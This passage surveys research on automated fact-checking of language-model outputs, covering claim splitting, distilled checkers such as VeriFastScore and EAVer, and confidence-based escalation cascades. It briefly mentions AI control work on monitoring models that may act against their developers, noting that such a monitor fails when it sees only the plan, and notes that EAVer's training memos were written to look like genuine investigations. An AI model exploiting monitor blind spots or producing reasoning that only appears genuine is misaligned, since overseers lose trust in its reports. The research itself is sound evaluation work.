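The hallucination counts include a correction for false alarms. George and Stuhlmüller reviewed about a hundred of the claims GPT-4 had checked. They agreed every time it called a claim supported, but only 66% of the time when it called one unsupported, so they multiplied the counts by two thirds. The correction doesn't account for hallucinations GPT-4 missed. They found none in their sample, but the HaluEval score suggests there could be some.

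The critiques also made errors easier for people to see. George and Stuhlmüller write that without the critiques they would probably have missed many of the errors, such as a claim that cited two abstracts when only one supported it. When Elicit gave similar work to non-expert contractors, their agreement on which claims were unsupported was only 38%. Making errors easier to see does not depend on higher accuracy, so this benefit applies to GPT-4 as well.

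When GPT-4 criticised its own summary as a whole and then revised it, the reported number of hallucinations rose from 1.55 to 2.13, but with claim-by-claim critiques it fell to 0.51. The comparison may overstate the benefit of splitting the critique, because for the whole-summary version GPT-4 was told to give very harsh, long and detailed feedback, which could have led it to invent faults.

The measured improvement also depends on which model counts the remaining errors. After ChatGPT revised its summaries using GPT-4's critiques, GPT-4 counted half as many hallucinations as before, but ChatGPT counted only 12% fewer. When ChatGPT wrote the critiques, ChatGPT counted 32% fewer and GPT-4 counted 10% more. A revision removes what the critic flagged, so the same model finds fewer errors when it acts as the judge. The table's figures for GPT-4 and ChatGPT average over several pairings of critic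 and judge, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

George and Stuhlmüller suggest training a model on its own revised summaries and repeating the process. This would be a form of the amplification and distillation loop, and would also teach the model any errors the checker accepted.

### When splitting makes a check more accurate

The main argument for splitting is that a checker can miss a false statement when it appears among true ones. In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) give two long claims about the gene variant APOE4. Both correctly state that the variant increases the production of one protein and a chemical change in another. The first also includes the statement that APOE4 delays the degeneration of certain neurons, which is true according to the test set, while the second includes the statement that APOE4 causes this degeneration. A model that judged each claim as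 a whole accepted both. When the claims were split, it rejected the false statement about the neurons. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the same reason for checking claims one at a time.

Experiments have not consistently found the predicted benefit. *MiniCheck* (2024) reported that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed results for smaller specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. It advised against splitting until it clearly improved accuracy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, still describes the evidence as mixed.

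Some of the disagreement comes from how the splitter works. Tran and colleagues compared two ways of splitting, using the same 8-billion-parameter model to judge the parts. They split the text once with their own instructions to keep every name and number, and once with a prompt from FActScore, a widely used 2023 method that breaks text into very small facts. The table shows how often the final verdict was right.

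| Test set | Whole claim | Careful split | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (Wikipedia) | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth (health) | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| LIAR-PLUS (politics) | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact (science) | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| CovidFact (COVID-19) | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |

Careful splitting raised accuracy on all five sets, though by only 0.2 points on FEVER, where most claims already make a single statement. The FActScore prompt lowered accuracy on three of the five. The largest gains came where the unsplit check was very poor. On SciFact, checking whole claims scored 54.1%. Of the 188 SciFact claims that Tran and colleagues count, 124 have the same verdict, so always giving that verdict would score 66%. The gain there is therefore weaker evidence that splitting would improve a check that already works well.

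The evidence supplied for each part matters too. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) studied 399 complex Twitter rumours from PHEMEPlus, a dataset that links each rumour to news articles from around the time of the event. One rumour said that a Germanwings jet carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The researchers split this rumour into four sub-claims, and annotators marked the sentences that settled each one and gave a verdict. They judged the sub-claim about the number of people on board false, based on a sentence saying that the plane carried 144 passengers and six crew.

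Akhter and colleagues then gave a 14-billion-parameter model different combinations of this material and asked it whether the whole rumour was true. They scored its answers by *macro-F1*. Each verdict gets an F1 score, which combines how often the model is right when it gives that verdict with the share it catches of all the rumours that should get that verdict. Macro-F1 averages these scores, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones.

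| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim with all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims, all the evidence repeated for each, no verdicts | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims, all the evidence repeated for each, human verdicts | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims, matching evidence for each, human verdicts | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims, matching evidence for each, no verdicts | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims, matching evidence for each, a model's verdicts | 0.596 |
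| Sub-claims, all the evidence repeated for each, a model's verdicts | 0.434 |

The best result was about 0.06 above the unsplit check, but it required both matching evidence and human verdicts on the sub-claims. A deployed checker has no human verdicts. With a model's verdicts instead, the gain was about 0.03, which is less than the typical variation between runs. With matching evidence but no verdicts, the score fell slightly below that of the unsplit check. On two other datasets, Akhter and colleagues had no verdicts and could only repeat all the evidence for each sub-claim. Splitting lowered macro-F1 there by 0.067 and 0.011, though the smaller loss could be due to chance.

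The model's verdicts on sub-claims were poor. It recognised 31% of the false sub-claims, and only 28% of those it called false actually were. However, the test set contained only about 20 false sub-claims. Akhter and colleagues argue that marking a sub-claim as unverified does less damage than a confident wrong verdict, but their results support this only weakly. A more cautious model, which left 35% of sub-claims unverified, led to a score of 0.584 with matching evidence, slightly below the other model's 0.596, and its results varied widely between runs.

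In a third set of experiments, sub-questions made checking less accurate. Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025), in *Think Right, Not More*, checked claims involving numbers, which could be true, false or conflicting (partly right). An 8-billion-parameter model produced ten lines of reasoning for each claim, and a second model, trained to recognise good reasoning, chose one. Splitting the claims into yes-or-no questions reduced macro-F1 from 53.2 to 51.8. Most of the loss was on conflicting claims, where F1 fell from 40.3 to 35.2, while the score on false claims rose by about a point. When the system took a majority vote of the ten verdicts instead, splitting made almost no difference overall.

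Chungkham and colleagues attribute the loss to *reasoning drift*, in which a model abandons a correct line of reasoning after misreading a detail or giving too much weight to a side issue. Some sub-questions concerned points that were not central to the claim, and the model drifted when it considered them. Their main example of drift, however, involves a claim the model had not split, that money sent home by Kenyans abroad had passed 400 billion shillings in 2021. One piece of evidence confirmed this and another gave a roughly equal sum in dollars, which the model treated as a contradiction. Chungkham and colleagues give no figure for how often sub-questions caused such errors. They also note that ten separate lines of reasoning already tend to cover different aspects of a claim, so splitting it adds less.

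A year earlier, *QuanTemp* (2024), which introduced the same dataset, had reported that splitting improved macro-F1 by 31.6%. Its checkers were smaller models trained to compare a claim with a passage. Together with the results from Elicit, where ChatGPT gained far more than GPT-4, this suggests that splitting helps weak checkers more than strong ones. Tran, Akhter, Chungkham and their colleagues used checkers with 8 to 14 billion parameters, so their experiments are poor evidence on whether splitting would make the strongest current models more accurate.

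### Training the splitter

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* tries to improve the split by training the splitter, an 8-billion-parameter model, and rewarding it when the checker reaches the right verdict. For each sentence, the splitter picks out what can be checked, replaces pronouns with names, notes relationships such as cause or sequence, and then writes the claims. It first learned these steps by distillation, from 13,700 examples written by a model about fifty times its size.

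Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward that has three equally weighted parts. One is for correct formatting. Another depends on the checker's verdict and equals

$$1 - (\bar{p} - \ell)^2,$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the geometric mean of the checker's probabilities that the individual claims are true, and $\ell$ is 1 if the sentence is supported and 0 if it isn't. If a supported sentence yields two claims that the checker rates at 0.9 and 0.4, $\bar{p}$ is 0.6 and the reward is 0.84. For the remaining part, a larger model applies a checklist to each claim. It asks, for instance, whether the claim makes a single checkable statement, names the people involved and adds nothing to the original.

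With the checklist removed, the reward covered only formatting and the checker's verdicts, and the splitter learned to split less. On a set of biographies, it averaged 1.5 claims per sentence instead of 2.0. This raised macro-F1 there, but lowered it from 68.6% to 64.9% on FELM, a set of longer answers outside the training data. The larger claims are also harder for a person to check.

With the full reward, the pipeline averaged 71.75% macro-F1 over six test settings. The FActScore prompt averaged 65.5% and produced nearly three times as many claims, each of which needs its own search and verdict. Prompting the much larger teacher model to split the text gave 71.1%. The trained splitter was not the best on FELM or on a set of long answers from Microsoft Copilot.

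Results on the long answers were poor with every splitter. With the trained splitter, the pipeline accepted 50% of the unsupported answers (its blind-spot rate) and rejected 39% of the supported ones. A competing method had a higher macro-F1 on the same set, 67.6% against 59.2%, but accepted 92% of the unsupported answers. The trained splitter did better on single sentences and short passages, where its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported text, was between 73% and 82%.

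Combining about 30 verdicts on each long answer is part of the difficulty. When the researchers switched to a checker that gave more extreme probabilities, macro-F1 on the Copilot answers fell to 19% because the pipeline rejected too many of them. The pipeline combines the claim scores with a harmonic mean, which a single score near zero can dominate. If 29 claims score 1 and one scores 0.001, the result is about 0.03, and the answer fails.

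### How splitting introduces errors

A claim can lose context when it is separated from the rest of its sentence. Tran and colleagues split a sentence about Einstein's theory of relativity and Nobel Prize, and the second part became "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921." A checker that sees only this part can't tell who "he" is. *A Graph-based Verification Framework for Fact-Checking* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a sub-claim about the producer of *Arabia Mountain* doesn't identify "the man." The paper's graph-based method avoids this problem by storing people and their relationships explicitly and checking parts with unknown names last.

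*The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests another remedy, rechecking each part with the full claim in view. This restores the context but could also bring back the problem that splitting was meant to solve, because the checker again receives the true statements along with any false one.

Rewriting claims so that they make sense alone can change their meaning. One sentence in a biography of the actor Harrison Ford names his parents as Dorothy, a former radio actress, and John William Ford, who worked in advertising. One splitter turned it into several claims, including one that Ford's father was a former radio actress named Dorothy. The pipeline then rejected the original sentence, which was true, because of the splitter's error. Tran and colleagues found other changes with the FActScore prompt. For example, it dropped the number from "1,000 years" and turned what people "said they thought" into a plain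 statement of what they believed.

A splitter can also silently correct an error. If an answer gives the wrong year and the splitter writes down the right one, the checker will approve a claim that isn't in the answer. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* describes a system that avoids this by copying claims word for word. However, copying leaves pronouns such as "he" in place, so a claim can lack the context needed to understand it. Research on AI control looks for ways to use AI models safely even if they might be working against their developers. This research has proposed factored-cognition monitoring and found that splitting helps a monitor when a trusted model does the splitting, but fails when the monitor sees only the plan.

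Splitting too finely produces duplicates. The FActScore prompt split the same sentence about Ford into "He was born in 1942", "He was born in July 1942" and many variants, along with "1942 is a year" and "July is a month". Checking duplicates wastes work, and each one is another chance for the checker to make a mistake. Under the strict combining rule, one failed claim is enough to reject the whole sentence, and with these claims the pipeline rejected the sentence about Ford even though it was true.

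If a compound claim is not split, the checker can accept it when the evidence supports only part of it. In a biography of the missionary Frederick Howard Taylor, the trained splitter left as one claim that he attended the Royal College of Surgeons, where he received three high honours. According to the evidence, he was a Fellow of the college and received three high honours. The checker accepted the claim, although being a Fellow does not show that he studied there. The researchers consider the correct verdict debatable. The same splitter kept a list of four musicians who had worked with the reggae producer Scientist as a single claim. The pipeline correctly accepted it, but if one name had been wrong, the three correct ones might have hidden the error.

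The strict rule, which *Reasoning-CV* (2025) writes as a logical "and" across the verdicts on the parts, can also reject a claim that people would consider true. Under this rule, the Germanwings rumour is false because it said 148 people were on board instead of 150. The dataset labels the rumour true, and Akhter and colleagues defend that label by arguing that the crash itself mattered more than the exact number in an early report. To reproduce that judgement, a checker would need to weight the parts by importance.

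Splitting an answer into claims is least able to catch errors that come from how the claims are combined. George and Stuhlmüller found summaries that implied a link between two independent findings. For example, a company memo might say that the chief executive resigned in March and that sales fell by a fifth in the following quarter. Both statements could be true and well sourced, but a reader will probably conclude that the resignation hurt sales, and that conclusion isn't on the checker's list of claims. *SoK* notes that a logically sound claim can still mislead because readers infer more than the evidence supports. It found no criterion in the work it surveys that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

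Overall conclusions can go unchecked in a similar way. Another of Elicit's example summaries opens with the uncited claim that the papers suggest creatine may improve cognition. It then cites one study whose results need replication and another that found better memory in vegetarians but not in meat-eaters. Because the opening claim has no citation, the cheaper version of Factored Verification would check the two findings but skip the conclusion drawn from them.

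## Training one model to do the claim-by-claim check in a single pass

Distilling a checker reduces the compute it needs, as does skipping sentences without a citation, which Elicit did. In *VERIFASTSCORE*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained one model to produce in a single call the claims and verdicts that a slower checker produces in dozens. Their model, VeriFastScore, still gives the user a list of claims but no longer judges each one separately.

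### The cost of the slow checker

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) designed the slow checker, VeriScore, to measure how factual a long answer is. For each sentence in the answer, an extraction model writes out the claims that an outside source could confirm and ignores opinions, advice and fiction. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim, and a verification model compares the claim with up to ten results.

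In the timings by Rajendhran and colleagues, an average response has 14 sentences and 23 claims, so VeriScore needs a total of 60 model calls and searches to check it.

| | VeriScore | VeriFastScore |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to extract claims | 14 | 1 call for both tasks |
| Calls to verify claims | 23 | – |
| Searches | 23 | 14 |
| Time spent searching | 21.4 s | 13.5 s |
| Time spent running models | 83.0 s | 9.5 s |
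| Total time | 104.4 s | 23.0 s |

Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times faster overall. The average times in the table give a ratio of only about 4.5, and they do not explain the difference.

Song and colleagues had already used distillation inside VeriScore. Prompting large models to check 400 answers cost them $1,038, so they trained one small model to imitate GPT-4's claim extraction and another to imitate GPT-4o's verification. The small verifier scored an F1 of 0.84 against human labels. Distillation made each call cheaper, but extraction and verification still ran as separate calls, which VeriFastScore merges.

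A claim that either checker labels "unsupported" may still be true. When people compared 320 claims with their search results, they found support for 55%, a contradiction for less than 3%, and inconclusive evidence for the rest. Song and colleagues also looked separately at 40 claims that VeriScore had labelled unsupported. One was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which may well be true, but no search result mentioned both the era and the stuffed tigers.

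### One call instead of many

VeriFastScore uses each sentence of the response as a search query before extracting any claims. It joins the snippets from all the results, about 186 of them, into one block of roughly 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). A version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters then reads the response and the evidence together and writes a list of claims, each labelled "supported" or "unsupported". The drawback of searching first is that a sentence beginning with "he" makes a poor query.

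All the verdicts in the training data came from VeriScore rather than from people. Rajendhran and colleagues started with about 4,100 responses from VeriScore's development. They then used GPT-4o-mini to pick out prompts likely to produce factual answers, collected about 4,900 more responses from five language models, and ran VeriScore on them. The student model learned to reproduce VeriScore's claims and labels, including its mistakes. In an example the paper gives of the training format, the claim that the Magna Carta began more than eight centuries ago is labeled unsupported, although several search results in the same prompt date it to June 1215.

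VeriScore labeled each claim using a separate search, and searching by sentence found only 17% of the same web pages. A training example could therefore label a claim "supported" when the page that supported it was missing from the prompt, which might teach the student model to guess. To limit this, Rajendhran and colleagues first trained the student on the evidence VeriScore had used, then on a mixture in which 40% of the evidence came from sentence searches. The second stage raised the student's agreement with VeriScore from 51% to 66% of claims.

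The task is hard without training. GPT-4o, given three worked examples, matched VeriScore on 19% of claims and left out 71%. Rajendhran and colleagues also tried to make the student even faster by having it output only a score, with no list of claims. They abandoned this version because its accuracy was 75% on the training data but 45% on new responses. Writing out the claims seems to be part of how the model does the task. Similarly, Kalwar and colleagues found that their student needed some written steps for graph colouring.

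### How a good average can hide changed verdicts

VeriFastScore's scores for individual responses correlate at 0.80 with VeriScore's when VeriFastScore uses evidence from sentence searches. When Rajendhran and colleagues used both checkers to compare 12 language models on 100 prompts, the models' average scores correlated at 0.94. Agreement on single claims was much lower. VeriFastScore gave the same label as VeriScore for 66% of VeriScore's claims and a different label for 17.6%. It left out 15%, and about 1% were ambiguous.

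The correlations are higher because the score for a response depends on how many claims have support, not on which ones. If a response contains $C$ claims and the checker supports $S$ of them, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R = \min\left(1, \frac{C}{K}\right),$$

where $K$ is the median number of claims in a response. The second term, $R$, stops a model from earning a high score by saying very little.

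Suppose VeriScore finds 20 claims in a response, supports 14 and rejects 6. The distilled model leaves out three of these claims, two that VeriScore supported and one that it rejected. Of the remaining 17, the distilled model rejects two that VeriScore supported and supports two that VeriScore rejected. The two checkers therefore agree on 13 of the 20 claims, or 65%, which is close to the measured rate. But the distilled model supports 12 of the 17 claims it lists, so $P$ is 71% instead of 70%. If $K$ is 16, the score rises only from 0.824 to 0.828, even though the distilled model flags just three of the six claims that VeriScore rejected.

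Averaging over many responses hides even more of the error. If errors are independent across responses, averaging 100 responses reduces their effect tenfold. Correlation also doesn't detect errors that affect every system equally, so a checker that scored all 12 models ten points too high could still correlate perfectly with VeriScore.

These errors matter little for ranking language models. But a checker that decides whether a memo can go out has to find the specific wrong figure in it, so the relevant measure is its blind-spot rate on single claims. The 66% agreement doesn't measure this rate, because it combines false alarms with missed errors and treats VeriScore as always right.

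### Tests against people's judgements

*VERIFASTSCORE* reports that its first author checked 401 of the model's claims, from 21 responses, against the evidence in the prompt. About 8.5% of the labels were wrong, and roughly three quarters of the errors marked an unsupported claim as supported. None of the claims was invented, but the model omitted claims in 29% of the responses, and in half of these it listed claims only from the last few sentences. VeriScore is less likely to omit claims because it makes a separate extraction call for every sentence.

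In a larger test, *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several checkers on 6,954 claims with human labels and on responses from VeriFastScore's own test set, whose labels came from VeriScore. The paper also introduced a new checker, EAVer, and ran VeriScore with GPT-4.1 instead of its small trained models.

| Checker | Unsupported claims accepted (human labels) | Unsupported claims accepted (VeriScore labels) | Macro-F1 (human labels) | Searches per response |
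|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore with GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 55.5% | 60.9 | 19.2 |
| VeriFastScore | 36.3% | 38.3% | 65.0 | 15.6 |
| EAVer | 35.9% | 41.6% | 74.1 | 3.1 |

On the human-labelled claims, the distilled checker accepted fewer of the unsupported ones than the pipeline it had learned from, but it still accepted more than a third of them. These rates cover only claims that the checker listed, so they don't count any it failed to list.

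The second column also shows that the slow checker's verdicts are unstable. When run with a different model, VeriScore accepted more than half of the claims it had originally rejected. Similarly, in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used VeriScore to compare five ways of training models to be more factual, and found that changing the source of evidence or the judging model moved the scores more than any of the training methods did. Some of the 17.6% of labels that VeriFastScore changed may therefore be no worse than the changes a second run of VeriScore would produce.

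The distilled checker did poorly on scientific texts. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured its balanced accuracy at 63% to 71% on five sets of general texts but 54% and 55% on two sets of scientific ones, where guessing would give 50%. VeriScore, the slow process, scored 60% and 62% on the scientific texts with GPT-4o-mini, although it gave verdicts on fewer sentences. With other models it scored between 52% and 72% on those texts, so it did not reliably solve the problem either.

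### What a reader can still inspect

The distilled checker, VeriFastScore, lists the claims it extracted and the label it gave each one, which makes its output much easier to inspect than a single score. A reader can look up a rejected claim or notice that a figure from the response is missing.

VeriFastScore's list of claims doesn't link each claim to the evidence used to judge it. VeriScore has a few search results for each claim, but a reader checking one of VeriFastScore's claims would have to look through all 186 snippets. The model also gives no reasons for its judgments, and Rajendhran and colleagues suggest that training it to write them could make it easier to trust.

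Separate verdicts are also easier to test. With VeriScore, an operator can rerun the verifier on one doubtful claim, changing only the model or only the evidence to see which affects the verdict. VeriFastScore writes its verdicts one after another in the same text, so each can depend on those before it, and rerunning the model may produce a different list of claims. Judging claims separately may also improve accuracy, as it did for ChatGPT in the Elicit experiments.

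EAVer restores some of the missing record by letting a reader see its search queries, evidence memos and verdicts. It groups claims about the same person or subject and rates its confidence in each claim. If it is highly confident about a whole group, it gives verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches and writes a one-line memo of the evidence before judging the group.

However, the memos may not show why the model reached a verdict. EAVer learned from 1,447 transcripts written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was given the correct labels and told that its output "must read as a genuine investigation". Zheng and colleagues had people spot-check the transcripts, and 98% of those inspected passed. The memos also seem to help somewhat, since EAVer accepted 36% of unsupported claims when it could reuse evidence through memos and 40% when it could not.

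### Whether to distil the checker

The best argument for a distilled checker is that it is fast enough to run on every output. At the average times above, VeriFastScore checks 100 responses in the time VeriScore needs for 22. Even if VeriScore never made a mistake, checking a random 22% of responses would find only about 22% of the unsupported claims. In the human-labelled test, VeriFastScore failed to flag 36% of the unsupported claims it listed, so running it on every response would find up to 64%. A good gate would narrow this difference by sending VeriScore the responses most likely to contain errors.

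Speed alone is a weaker argument for a single pass, because separate calls can run at the same time. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) needed a fast check to reward a model during training. They sent VeriScore's calls in parallel to a pool of 70-billion-parameter models, which cut the time per response from two minutes to under five seconds without merging any verdicts. They used the original VeriScore for the final evaluation, partly to show that their model had not simply learned to satisfy the faster version.

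Running calls in parallel saves time but not computation. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), parallel calls reduced VeriScore's time from 234.5 to 10.9 seconds, but the models still processed about 335,000 tokens per response. VeriFastScore processes about 4,000 tokens of evidence, plus the response and its instructions. An operator with millions of outputs therefore has reason to distil the checker, while one with few outputs and plenty of hardware has little.

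Because VeriFastScore checks every output with little compute and lists the claims individually, the operator can also run a slower check on the disputed ones. If a reader disputes three of 23 verdicts, checking those claims separately takes three searches and three verification calls instead of the full 60 steps. Such disputes could be common. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit in which only about half of the claims flagged by a checker were real hallucinations, even in the best of four versions of the system.

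VeriFastScore was trained on VeriScore's labels, so the two may share mistakes, and an appeal to VeriScore could repeat an error that came from those labels. A different model that runs its own search for evidence would be more likely to catch the error. Disputes and second opinions don't help with claims the distilled checker left off its list, so the operator also needs to run the slow extraction step on a random sample of responses and compare the two lists.

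## Escalating only the claims a cheap checker is unsure of

If a cheap checker attaches a probability to each verdict, a gate can automatically send the doubtful ones to a slower checker, without waiting for a reader to dispute them. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested this arrangement on 495 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a given document.

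The cheap checker is Jev, a commercial *decision model* from TypeSafe. It takes a claim, the evidence and a list of permitted answers, and returns one of the answers with a probability but no text. The expensive checker is GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, prompted to reply with a single word. Both models classified every claim, and Do Rosario and Atef simulated a cascade from the stored verdicts.

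Both models judge a claim without splitting it into parts, although they must call it unsupported if any important part lacks support. The experiment therefore tests the gate but provides no evidence about decomposition in the slow stage.

If Jev gives a probability $p$ that a claim is supported, its confidence in its verdict is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. For example, if $p = 0.1$, Jev judges the claim unsupported with 90% confidence. When the confidence reaches a threshold, Jev's verdict stands. Otherwise, Astra's verdict replaces it. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes this kind of rule as appealing because an operator can add it to existing models without retraining them.

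### Similar accuracy, different errors

The main measure is balanced accuracy, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of supported claims accepted} + \text{share of unsupported claims rejected}).$$

Balanced accuracy matters here because the 11 datasets have very different mixtures of supported and unsupported claims. In one of them, 38 of the 45 claims are unsupported, so a checker that rejected everything would be right 84% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. The figure that do Rosario and Atef report is the average of the balanced accuracies on the 11 datasets.

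They also report the *false-verification rate*, the share of unsupported claims that a checker accepts. This is the same as the blind-spot rate. In the table, "perfect routing" means escalating exactly the claims that Jev gets wrong, which no real gate could do.

| System | Balanced accuracy | False verification | Share escalated | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.27% | 23.2% | none | $0.048 |
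| Cascade | 74.10% | 19.2% | 29.9% | $2.92 |
| Astra alone | 73.83% | 14.1% | all | $8.93 |
| Perfect routing | 82.91% | 12.1% | 20.2% | $1.60 |

The cascade costs about a third as much as Astra and has about the same balanced accuracy. The difference of 0.27 points has a 95% confidence interval from −3.85 to 4.15, so the data don't show which is more accurate. However, the cascade accepts more of the 198 unsupported claims than Astra does, about 38 compared with 28. Jev accepts 46.

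Astra accepts 18 fewer unsupported claims than Jev but rejects 25 more supported ones, so its lower false-verification rate comes from being stricter rather than more accurate. An operator could also make Jev stricter, without escalating anything, by accepting a claim only when its probability is well above 50%. Jev would then also reject more supported claims.

### Escalating the same share at random

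The cascade saves money because it sends only about 30% of claims to Astra, no matter which claims it picks. To test whether the saving depended on Jev's confidence, Do Rosario and Atef escalated 30.9% of the claims at random. This cost $2.81 per thousand claims and scored 73.36%, which they also could not distinguish from Astra's 73.83%.

This is expected when two checkers have nearly the same accuracy. A random mixture of their verdicts should score between the two, which here is a range of only half a point. The small gap also means that an operator who cared only about balanced accuracy would have no reason to escalate. The cascade costs 61 times as much as Jev alone and scores 0.83 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

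Selecting claims by confidence beat random selection at all six escalation shares tested, by 0.65 to 2.51 points. But only one of the six results lay outside the range that random selection produced. That result came from the threshold that scored best on these same claims, so it was the most likely to overstate the benefit.

The evidence for the confidence gate is somewhat stronger on false verification. Based on the rates for Jev and Astra alone, escalating 30.9% of claims at random should lower the false verification rate to about 20.4%, and the gate lowered it to 19.2%. With 64.8% of claims escalated, random selection should give about 17.3%, while the gate reached 13.6%, slightly below Astra's own rate, at a cost of $6.43 per thousand claims. The difference at this higher escalation rate is about seven of the 198 unsupported claims. Both gate results use thresholds chosen on the same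 claims used to score them.

### Why a good score can miss the checker's own mistakes

Jev's probabilities separate supported from unsupported claims well, with an *AUROC* of 0.868 on this test. AUROC, the usual measure, is the chance that a randomly chosen supported claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

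A gate depends on Jev's confidence being higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones, but the AUROC for separating the two is only 0.722.

A checker can separate supported claims from unsupported ones well even when its confidence doesn't help find its mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a checker scores ten supported claims and ten unsupported ones. It gives a 95% probability of being supported to nine of the supported claims and one of the unsupported, and 5% to the rest. Its AUROC for separating the claims is 0.9. But its confidence is 95% on all twenty verdicts, including the two wrong ones, so a gate based on confidence can't pick out the mistakes, and the AUROC for finding them is 0.5.

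Jev is less extreme, but it still makes confident mistakes. Among claims to which it gave about a 5% chance of being supported, people had labelled 29% as supported. A gate that escalates only claims below 90% confidence would let those rejections stand. Jev was also wrong on ten claims for which it reported complete certainty. Its confidence is still useful, because on the 35% of claims where it was most confident, it accepted only 2.1% of the unsupported ones.

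Better calibration alone would not fix the escalation gate. A checker that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every claim is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to choose which claims to escalate.

Even if a gate found every mistake Jev made, Astra could correct only some of them. Jev was wrong on 100 claims, and Astra was also wrong on 66 of them, about three times as many shared errors as two independent checkers would make. Escalating only the 34 claims that Astra corrects would give the same accuracy as perfect routing and cost about $0.66 per thousand claims instead of $1.60.

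Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, separate predicting whether the small model is wrong from predicting whether escalating would help. Disagreement among a small model's ten answers to each school mathematics problem predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.871, but predicted whether a larger model would correct them with an AUROC of only 0.734. The small model's answers contain no direct information about what the larger one can do.

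### Choosing the threshold on separate data

If an operator tries several thresholds on a set of labelled claims and keeps the best, that threshold's score is partly due to luck, because it happens to suit the mistakes in that set. New claims will contain different mistakes.

Do Rosario and Atef measured this effect. With the threshold chosen and scored on the same 495 claims, the cascade appeared to reach 75.82% accuracy at $1.62 per thousand claims, escalating 17.2% of them. They then used *cross-fitting*, which divides the claims into five groups and applies to each group a threshold chosen on the other four. Averaged over 200 divisions, accuracy fell to 74.10% and the cost rose to $2.92. The paper corrects an earlier article in which Do Rosario had published the more favorable result.

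The choice of threshold was also unstable. In 669 of 1,000 fitting rounds, the procedure chose a threshold of 0.80, which escalates 17.2% of claims. In 253 rounds, it chose the highest available threshold, which escalates 64.8%. The reported escalation rate of 29.9% is an average over these different policies, so an operator who deployed the cascade would probably not see that rate.

The sample is too small to settle most of the comparisons. One dataset has only four unsupported claims, so changing the verdict on one of them moves the overall score by 1.1 points, twice the gap between Jev and Astra. An earlier run of Jev on the same claims scored 0.8 points lower. Astra might have done better with a prompt that let it reason in writing. The costs are list prices multiplied by token counts. Because the cascade is a simulation, the results don't account for retries or the delay of a second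 call.

Both researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which Do Rosario founded. The company offers claim verification as part of its product and pays to use both providers' models. It has a commercial interest in cheap verification, yet the paper gives a lot of space to results against the cascade. The researchers released every prediction, so others can repeat the analysis.

### Cascades with a stronger second model

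Escalation can help more when the second model is clearly better than the first. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested this at the education nonprofit Khan Academy. The task was to read a student's conversation with an AI about a math problem and decide whether the student had shown a particular piece of understanding. Three experts had judged each of 2,100 such cases, and their majority verdict counted as correct.

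A small model gave a verdict and then stated a probability, from 0 to 100, that the verdict was right. Verdicts with low stated confidence went to a larger model from the same company. The table gives *kappa*, which measures agreement with the experts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model family | Small model | Cascade | Large model | Share escalated | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
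| Claude | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 7% | 76% |
| GPT | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 47% | 49% |
| Gemini | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 13% | 81% |

The savings are relative to using the large model for everything. The loss of agreement was small enough to be chance for Claude and GPT, but not for Gemini. The small Gemini model was right only 89.5% of the time, yet it used only three confidence values, all close to 100. Even the highest threshold tested, 99%, escalated just 13% of its decisions, and too many mistakes remained among the rest.

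Burleigh attributes the loss to Gemini's uninformative confidence. That seems to explain why the cascade could not match the large model, but the gate still did much better than chance. It raised kappa from 0.740 to 0.783 by escalating 13% of decisions, whereas escalating the same share at random would be expected to raise it to only about 0.75. The low-confidence decisions were much harder than the rest, so the confidence values helped identify mistakes, but there were too few distinct values for an operator to escalate more decisions when accuracy mattered more.

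The small GPT model had the opposite problem. Its stated confidence was lower than its accuracy, and the cascade sent nearly half its decisions to the large model, including many moderately easy ones. This protected accuracy but gave up much of the saving.

Burleigh chose the thresholds on the same decisions used for scoring, as Do Rosario and Atef had in their first analysis, but cross-validation changed kappa by less than 0.005. Burleigh had four times as many decisions, and the score didn't depend on a few claims in small datasets, so chance variation could inflate it less.

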